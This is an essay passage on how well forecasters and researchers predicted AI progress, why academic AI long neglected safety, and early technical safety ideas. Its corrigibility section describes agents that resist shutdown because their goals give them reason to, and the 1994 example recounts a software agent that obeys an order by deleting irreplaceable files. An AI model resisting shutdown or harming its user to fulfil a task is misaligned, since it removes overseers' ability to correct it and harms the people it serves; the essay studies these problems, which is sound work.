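The four outcomes weren't independent, however, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. At the other extreme, if the least likely outcome always came with the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the specialists and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figures are somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence. So the superforecasters were very probably biased towards expecting too little from AI. The evidence that the specialists were biased in the same way is weaker but still fairly good.

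Caution made the superforecasters less accurate here. A 2.3% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well on most subjects. In 2022, AI's many past disappointments would have lowered estimates made this way.

People who expected human-level AI soon forecast 2025 benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks related to AI research, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the participants underestimated AI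 companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

This result does not show that their date of 2030 is also right. Forecasting test scores for the next year is easier than forecasting them three years ahead, and a system can do well on tests without being able to do most intellectual work. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people who expect human-level AI soon must be getting carried away by each new model.

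The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI specialists, economists, other experts and superforecasters, which it surveys every month. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

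The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems, so the question was settled about fourteen years early. The median forecast gets a respectable score of 0.16. It does less well on timing, because a 60% chance over fifteen years means only about a 6% chance in the first year if the yearly chance is constant. But some of the experts gave high numbers because Google DeepMind had said it was close to solving another of the problems, and they would presumably have put more of the probability in the early years.

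In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures this by how long the task takes a human expert, and counts a model as able to handle a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Most of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months therefore came in less than three weeks.

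For eight-hour tasks, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may not have succeeded 80% of the time, so this evidence is not conclusive, but 2030 already looks late.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

In the same survey, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date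 was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, so AGI is less likely by then than the date suggests. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

Some well-known people expect human-level AI much sooner. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to define universal intelligence, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's forecast has a probability and a deadline, which John McCarthy's "between 5 and 500 years" lacked. The squared error of the 65% estimate will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not.

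Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil is less convinced. In a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

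The disagreement is partly about definitions. The panel's AGI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job and be reasonably cheap, while full automation includes physical work. But the definitions can't explain all of it, because Erdil's median is ten years earlier than the panel's even though his standard is harder to meet in that it includes physical work. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

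### Did the caution go stale?

One explanation would give both sides of the dispute something. Perhaps researchers were right to be cautious in the 1970s, and went wrong later because nobody was revising the estimate. Here are the main surveys in order, with the wait that each implies:

| Year | People answering | What had to arrive | Median or 50% date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 63 | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 years |
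| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 | About 30 years |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 years |

People who kept quiet about human-level AI in the 1970s because they thought it was decades away were right about the timing. A typical survey respondent in 1972 expected it to take about 50 years. After 54 years, AI can do a great deal of intellectual work, though not clearly most of it.

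A forecast of 2022 made in 1972 would probably have ended up closer than the 2061 that researchers gave in 2016. The definitions differ, since the 2016 forecast was for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is harder than matching an adult, the standard used in 1972. Even so, the field expected to wait about half a century in 1972 and still expected something like that 44 years later.

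Predicting the same wait year after year made sense if human-level AI depended on missing ideas, as McCarthy thought. An estimate left unrevised from the mid-1970s to about 2010 probably lost little accuracy. After 2012, however, neural networks began to improve quickly at one task after another, and researchers had new evidence nearly every year. The 50% date for all tasks still barely moved between 2016 and 2022, which is the best evidence that the old caution was out of date.

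Grace's team surveyed hundreds of researchers in 2016 and again in 2022, and the tournament's participants spent months on their forecasts and had incentives to be accurate. Both groups still expected too little progress, so more polling would not have been enough to correct the field's expectations. Researchers lacked feedback before the 2020s, because almost none of them had forecast a test score two or three years ahead and then found out how wrong they were.

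The panel's members do get feedback, and they have begun to raise their estimates. Nine months after its first survey, the institute again asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious, raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

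## Whether the modesty norm left safety unstudied

Researchers who expected human-level AI to be decades away could still have studied how to control it. Critics of the modesty norm claim that academic AI researchers did almost no such work before about 2010, and that the norm was the reason. They are mostly right about the lack of work, but it is much harder to show that the norm caused it, because researchers had other reasons to neglect the subject and had neglected it before the norm existed.

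### What researchers worked on before 2010

Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, spoke on the 1984 panel about an AI winter. He had come from a seminar where the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov brought together people from all walks of life to draft a "human impact statement" for AI. Waldrop found their fears as strong as their hopes. They worried that computers might help governments spy on them, put them out of work, and make life more rigid and impersonal. In the transcript that McDermott and colleagues published, Waldrop urges researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" by thinking soberly about the problems and taking a position as a community. If people expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he argued, they could reasonably expect AI researchers to care about AI's effects.

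Nobody took up the proposal. Roger Schank, who spoke next, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and the discussion turned to research money, conferences and master's degrees. But even if the field had done everything Waldrop asked, it would have produced studies of unemployment and surveillance. Despite the reference to Frankenstein, he did not mention machines that escape their makers' control.

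Waldrop came closer in 1987, in an article for the AAAI's magazine. He wrote that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers meant them to, so perhaps the field needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The encyclopedia article *Machine ethics* treats this as the first use of the term, but dates the field to a 2005 AAAI symposium. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, introduced the subject to readers of the same magazine. They wanted to build agents that make ethical decisions well. That overlaps with safety research, but someone can work on it without asking what happens when the agent is more capable than the people supervising it.

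Asimov's stories also prompted technical work. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Clarke (1993) discussed what the laws implied for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in the magazine IEEE Computer. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, both then at the University of Washington, tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. Etzioni also ran the 2016 poll of AAAI fellows about superintelligence.

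Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagined a user who tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files, so it obeys the order and harms the person who gave it. To prevent this, they gave the agent two kinds of constraint. The stronger kind, which they called "dont-disturb", protects some condition C for the whole length of a plan. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the agent's jth action. Then, for any object x,

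if C(x) is true in W₀, it must be true in every Wⱼ

The agent does not have to fix anything that was already wrong. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can never contradict one another. The weaker kind of constraint, "restore", only requires C(x) to be true again when the plan is finished, and does not apply if the goal itself makes that impossible. A dont-disturb constraint overrides a direct order, so the agent may refuse to delete a file, but it would not refuse a job merely because the job left a drawer open.

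In the disk example, the user might require every file to be either on the disk or on a backup tape. Before the program adds "delete this paper" to its plan, it works out that the deletion would break this constraint if the tape has no copy. It must then copy the paper to tape first, find another way to free up space, or refuse the job. The check is quick. However, Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent had all the relevant information about its world, that nothing else changed that world, and that every action had predictable effects. Someone also had to specify in advance what counted as harm. They presented the method as an illustration and ended with a long list of open questions.

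Few people seem to have answered Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) described their paper, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, as a response to it. The modesty norm does not explain the small response well, because Weld and Etzioni had shown that researchers could work on the problem of harmful agents without making any forecast, using planning methods that most of their colleagues already understood. They also said that Asimov's robot brain was not yet within their grasp.

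In 1995, a year after the call to arms, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the question came from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young critic unsettles a panel of eminent literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The textbook compares this to AI researchers' confusion when asked what will happen if they succeed. It also mentions two futurists, Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that the human race's survival might seem less important once it had created something more intelligent. The passage ends by calling this "something to think about, anyway". Russell later put the passage on his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

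The textbook did not give readers a problem to work on. In an interview in *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said that in 1994 he could see that systems smarter than their makers raised a question of control, just as a gorilla might well doubt that its ancestors should have produced humans. But he did not understand well why people would lose control of machines they had designed themselves. The book became the standard text at more than 1,300 universities, so a great many students encountered the question, which suggests that the field had no strict taboo against raising it.

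A few academics wrote about controlling machines more capable than people. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, collects their statements. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral dissertation on superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind, and concluded that careful preparation might avert disaster. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, argued that superintelligent systems would converge on certain potentially dangerous goals. A separate engineering literature dealt with software safety, and Weld and Etzioni asked how their work related to it but did not answer. It is therefore fair to say that academic AI did almost no work on controlling machines at or above the human level, though it made some attempts to stop programs from harming their users.

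### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The AAAI made its own assessment of AI's long-term future near the end of the period when the modesty norm was strongest. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel in 2008, partly in response to people outside the field. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given the "rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also compared the new ideas about technology to religious belief in the Rapture.

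Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, most of them prominent in the field, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Manuela Veloso, Milind Tambe and Sebastian Thrun. Another member, David Waltz, had made one of the few 1980s forecasts of human-level AI. Margaret Boden, Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich and Peter Stone, among the public sceptics of 2016 and 2017, were also members.

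Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, after several months of discussion by email and phone. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of transferring genes between organisms. The chairs liked the symbolism but stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had already halted some experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers found somewhat disappointing.

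Horvitz and Selman (2009) published interim findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel had worked in three subgroups. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, on handing tasks back and forth between people and machines, and on machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build more capable viruses or to study their victims. The subgroup on ethical and legal issues considered who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, for example in choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon, and how people would respond to machines that simulated feelings.

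The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" addressed the questions that critics of the modesty norm care about. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were sceptical overall that one would happen. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. They also wanted to direct people's attention to shorter-term problems they could act on.

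The panel's members still agreed that, to minimise unexpected outcomes, more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, which would count as safety research. Some members also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, distinguish its possible forms, and find out how likely and how dangerous each would be.

This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public. Someone can think an event unlikely and still want a better estimate, but public reassurance should rest on firmer grounds than that. Horvitz and Selman did not quantify "low likelihood", and the only reason for comfort in their summary is the slow pace of progress. The panel also treated its two kinds of worry differently. It knew of no case in which anyone had used AI to build a more capable virus, yet it recommended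 starting defensive research before there was evidence of one. Nobody had seen a loss of control either, but there the panel proposed some research and a message that people need not worry. The difference is partly reasonable, because viruses already existed and criminals had an obvious motive to improve them.

David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, was less comfortable than its summary suggested. In July 2009 he told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers might outthink humans within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction" would begin later, in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Fortnow disagreed. He thought people had a kind of self-awareness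 and reasoning that no machine could have.

Somebody later wrote to McAllester asking whether the panel had made progress in sharing its reasons with the public. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally did not think anyone should dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. He did not give the panel's reasons. "Overall skeptical" may well have described the majority accurately, but it hid that the person leading the discussion of control disagreed. If the panel had published each member's probability, readers could have seen how far apart the members were.

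The press did not convey the reassurance anyway. The New York Times headlined its report with scientists' worry that machines might outsmart people, though the article said that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. Mitchell came away wanting to speak out more, especially about how much personal data companies and governments were collecting.

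### How opinion had changed five years later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman explained why its members had felt no great urgency. Warnings about risk "came from outside AI", he wrote, and seemed too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason only if someone described the world to them. Thrun's robot car of 2005 had driven more or less blind. Now that programs could perceive their surroundings, researchers could connect perception to everything else they had built. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance.

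Russell changed his mind at about the same time. In 2010, when the third edition of his textbook came out, people who thought superhuman AI might be a bad thing were still mostly outsiders. By 2013 he believed the issue belonged in the mainstream. In *The Future of AI*, Russell took the textbook's old question to that year's main international AI conference. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for the panel, which included Thrun and Henry Kautz, who had just finished a term as AAAI president.

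Although researchers had become more concerned, Selman saw no consensus about what to do. He pointed out that the biologists of 1975 had it easier, because their experiments carried immediate risks that physical containment reduced. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He saw more promise in safeguards such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor it as it runs. These resemble the verification research that the panel had recommended in 2009. Researchers had become more concerned because of new evidence about what machines could do, not because anybody had lifted a ban on the topic.

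### Why Yoshua Bengio set the risk aside

Yoshua Bengio, one of the people who made deep learning work, has given the most detailed explanation by a leading researcher of why he neglected safety. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote in 2023 that for most of a career begun in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his work, because the results were so far from human abilities and the work was only academic. As AI became an industry, he took up its social effects and helped write a declaration on responsible AI, but he still thought the possibility of losing control was far in the future.

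He had good reason to think harder about it by 2019, when he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He followed its argument about machines whose goals differ from ours, but continued his research and felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way". He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would enjoy great benefits long before AI became dangerous. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also supposed that such distant machines would work quite differently from present ones, which made safeguards hard to design. He was glad that some people studied safety, but did not think of joining them.

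When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it worked. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at the deliberate reasoning he had been trying to add to neural networks, although its design had probably changed little. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

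Bengio also gives a psychological explanation. He writes that most people want to believe their work is useful and good, so it is painful to consider that it might contribute to something terribly destructive. Researchers therefore brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He includes himself among them, and asks people on both sides of the debate to examine the motives behind their certainty.

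Bengio does not say in this account that he feared ridicule, or that a grant or a colleague's good opinion depended on his silence. He also continued to neglect the risk for about three years after reading Russell's book, while DeepMind and OpenAI were talking openly about general intelligence. His belief that the danger was remote and his attachment to his work seem enough to explain the neglect. Still, people who have absorbed a norm may not notice it, and he was recalling his earlier thinking after a dramatic change of mind. If colleagues had regularly discussed when human-level AI might arrive, someone might have asked him to defend "decades to centuries" sooner.

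### Was the norm to blame?

The habit of pursuing human-level AI without asking what would follow is older than the modesty norm, so the norm can at most have prolonged it. The field's founders openly expected human-level machines within a generation, yet they did no more about safety than their more modest successors. When Irving John Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone raised the point outside science fiction. In 1970, while optimism was still high, he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

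People who later rejected the norm provide some evidence on the other side. Legg said openly that he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and also wrote about its dangers. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders required it to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Perhaps researchers who talk freely about human-level AI are more likely to consider its risks. But Legg also expected it much sooner than most academics did, which could explain both his openness and his concern.

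McAllester was modest about dates but still favoured safety research. In a blog post that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He preferred John McCarthy's answer that it would take five to five hundred years, and concluded that with so much uncertainty it was prudent to think about how to make AI friendly. Refusing to name a year therefore need not lead to neglect of safety, though treating the whole subject as unserious might.

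Some direct testimony suggests that researchers did treat the subject as taboo. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He half-joked that this was risky to admit among respectable scientists, whose company he hoped he was in. Russell later reported that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. A taboo would produce this kind of gap between private and public views. But neither man names anyone who gave up a research project because of it, and Russell was describing the years after 2010, when the evidence had changed.

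One rival explanation, that there was nothing to study, fits the timing well. Weld and Etzioni wrote their paper when Etzioni was building software agents that could issue commands on a real computer, and opinion shifted in the 2010s once computer vision worked. But if this were the whole explanation, we would expect theorists to have studied safety anyway, because some questions do not need a working system. In his slides, for example, Russell asks whether one can prove that an agent will never change its own goals. Theorists could have posed that question in 1995, and a search of journals and conference submissions would show how many tried.

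Funders' priorities are another possible explanation. Sponsors in the 1990s wanted applications, and few would have paid for work on machines that did not exist. But Weld and Etzioni thanked the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation for part of their funding, so public money could support a paper on harmful agents, at least when its methods also served ordinary planning. Records of rejected grant applications would help test this explanation. If hardly anyone applied for money to study the control of advanced systems, funders were not the main obstacle. If people did apply, the comments would show whether reviewers wanted a practical use, found the method weak, or objected to the topic.

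The warnings also came from people AI researchers did not regard as colleagues. Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist better known for his novels, and Bill Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. Selman's account suggests that researchers discounted such warnings partly because of who gave them. If so, the same argument should have been better received from an insider, and to some extent it was, since Russell got a panel at a leading conference within months of changing his mind. But the technology was also improving, so stronger evidence may have helped as much as who was speaking. McAllester was as much of an insider, but the summary of the 2009 panel did not include his view.

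Attachment to the work is harder to test, because nearly everyone who knew the technology well had built a career on it. Russell said in 2017 that his colleagues' arguments for ignoring the control problem failed in such simple ways that they looked like a defensive reaction. He also considered that the cause might be inertia, or that he might be mistaken himself. The best test would compare active researchers with people who had the same training but had left the field. If attachment caused the neglect, those who had left should have been more concerned, given the same evidence.

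Many researchers may have thought that the work could wait. When Katja Grace's team surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, half of those who answered gave at least a 41% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to Slate Star Codex, researchers also found it plausible that machines' goals could cause major problems, but saw little point in working on this yet. The answers were anonymous, so fear of colleagues cannot explain them. We don't know what researchers would have said in 1995, because nobody asked them then.

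The members of the AAAI panel discussed these questions privately by email for months before they met at Asilomar. If those messages survive, they could help show whether members worried about the field's reputation or thought the danger was too remote to study.

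## Whether earlier safety research would have helped

Many AI researchers thought that work on controlling human-level machines could wait. If they were right, the field lost little by neglecting it, whatever the reason. Whether they were right depends on how long the work takes and whether anyone can do it before knowing how the machines will be built.

### How long preparation takes

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, once compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the right time to start on a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. Suppose astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would have suggested waiting until 2068. Governments would have begun an emergency project at once, because they could not have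 said in advance how much time they needed. In other words,

latest safe starting date = arrival date − preparation time

The median respondent in the 1972 poll expected human-level AI in 2022. Someone who accepted that date could have waited until 2012 to start safety research if it takes ten years, but only until 1982 if it takes forty. "It is fifty years away" is therefore an incomplete argument for delay without an estimate of how long the research would take, and hardly any researcher who relied on the argument gave one.

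The asteroid is an easier case than AI, however, because astronomers could work out its size and orbit, and the asteroid itself would not change by 2069. Bengio once set safety aside partly because it is hard to design safeguards for a machine nobody can describe.

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 method for preventing harm illustrates his point. It relied on a planner's explicit list of facts about its world. A language model has no such list for a programmer to check, so the method would be of little direct use today. But the problem of an obedient agent that does harm is still as relevant as it was then.

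Yet the argument failed in Bengio's own case. In 2019 he was training neural networks, and the systems that changed his mind less than four years later were also neural networks. The argument is sound only for people who are far from the final design, and researchers close to it may not know that they are.

### Which early work keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant catastrophe does the most good. He called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. People who start later know more about the threat and have better tools.

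Ord also gave reasons to start early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. People who acquire skills or influence early have longer to use them. Early recruits can recruit others, so an hour spent on building a field might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has what Ord called serial depth, which means that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

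He thought it quite plausible that specific technical research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on the field's growth or direction has ten times as much. These were guesses, but the point about growth is easy to check. If a field grows by 15% a year, starting ten years sooner makes it about four times as large at any later date, until it runs out of people to recruit.

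Ord made an exception for early technical research that helps show whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. The field badly needed both kinds in the 1990s, when even Russell and Norvig's textbook contained no safety problem for students to work on.

Ord's opinion has not changed much. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He lists founding a research field and doing foundational research among the projects that bring benefits only after many years. He also points out that transformers did not exist nine years earlier, so anyone planning for 2035 should expect the technology to change again. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues for a balanced portfolio but agrees that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete.

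*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows what specialists could foresee at the time. It drew on suggestions from a conference held in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. For the long term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed research on proving that self-modifying programs stay within their specifications, on "containers" for systems that might misbehave, on inferring people's values from their behaviour, and on agents that do not resist being switched off. They thought theoretical and practical work on such agents looked tractable. The last two proposals did not require an advanced model, so they are good tests of what earlier researchers could have done.

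### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the programmer has to specify what earns a reward. Russell proposed the reverse problem in 1998. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out what rewards would explain it. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), years before Ng's remark about Mars. They looked for reward functions that satisfy the condition

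expected total reward of the observed behaviour ≥ expected total reward of any alternative

Suppose a driver can take a motorway in 10 minutes or a back road in 12, and always chooses the back road. If the driver minds every minute equally, something about the back road must be worth at least 2 extra minutes to them. One day roadworks stretch the back road to 16 minutes, and the driver takes the motorway. The back road's advantage must be worth no more than 6 minutes, and further choices would narrow the range.

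Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a driver who cared about nothing, including time, could have made these choices. Ng and Russell dealt with this problem by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the task into a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

Inverse reinforcement learning could have come much earlier, because economists and control engineers already had much of the mathematics, but few AI researchers were working on the problem. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?" in 1964, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites it. Russell's 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, cites work from 1978 in which the economist Thomas Sargent estimated firms' demand for labour by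 assuming that they planned ahead rationally. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recounts that the economist John Rust also developed a way to learn the costs that guide people's decisions.

The modesty norm was still in force when AI researchers asked how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and it does not seem to have got in their way. Ng and Russell's abstract mentions teaching skills by demonstration and finding out what natural systems optimise, but not dangerous machines. Ordinary curiosity was enough to lead them to one of the ideas safety researchers later wanted.

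The biggest success of inverse reinforcement learning so far has been in navigation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that learning drivers' preferences from their routes improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide. Researchers are also starting to use the method to find out what language models have learned to pursue. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a model's outputs as behaviour and calculates the probability of each of many possible reward functions, so that an auditor can see how much doubt remains. But *IR³* (2026), which describes a similar tool, notes that people have made little use of the method to audit models after training. A thirty-year head start would have given auditors a more mature technique, though researchers would have had no language models to test it on while they developed it.

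### Agents that accept correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) summarises the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three colleagues set out in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, should not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and should not try to get the button pressed. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

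An early proposal, utility indifference, was to compensate the agent for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, so that it had nothing to gain by interfering with its shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) explains that this is not enough, because the agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to build only obedient successors.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried a different approach. Their robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives the action a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. The expected values are:

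- act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switch off: 0
- wait for a human who always decides correctly: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, but this depends on the human's judgment. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 46%. A robot that is more confident in the action should tolerate fewer mistakes. If it gives the action a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, it should act without waiting when the human is wrong more than about 10% of the time.

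This calculation doesn't need a trained model, or even a computer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their main result is exactly analogous to a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931 and that the well-known proof dates from 1967. Irving John Good wrote that proof two years after he described the intelligence explosion. Alan Turing had raised the possibility of turning off the power "at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio talk. Good therefore had the theorem, an account of the danger and the idea that machines should serve people almost fifty years before anyone combined them.

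An earlier result would still have left much to do. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to do what is best for a human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes agents that learn human values but start with a mistaken model of what those values could be. Such agents can violate every condition for shutdown. Russell's wider programme has the same weakness, as the Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* explains. A robot that never considers that someone might value paperclips differently at weekends cannot learn this from any amount of evidence, while one that considers every possible exception learns almost no general rules.

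*Human Control* reports that by 2023 nobody had found an algorithm that gives a system a reason to accept correction, even across a plausible range of toy examples. Researchers have proposed more methods since, including one in *Corrigibility Transformation* that can apply to any goal. If Good's contemporaries had started on the problem, then by the 1980s researchers might have had either a working design or good evidence that the simple designs fail.

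The more certain benefit would have been to the field's reputation. The off-switch game is a precise problem with a short proof, an interesting answer and obvious follow-up questions. If the 1995 textbook had included it as an exercise, students would have learned that they could study how to control advanced machines without predicting when the machines would arrive. The game fits Ord's exception for early research that makes a subject respectable well.

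### Learning from people's preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a program for a task that people can recognise when they see it done well, but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. Two of their co-authors were Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. A simulated robot moves about, a person watches two clips of it lasting one or two seconds each, and the person says which is better. One neural network learns to predict these choices by giving every clip a score, and another learns to move so as to earn high scores. If the clips' scores are r₁ and r₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

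e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of a person's time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

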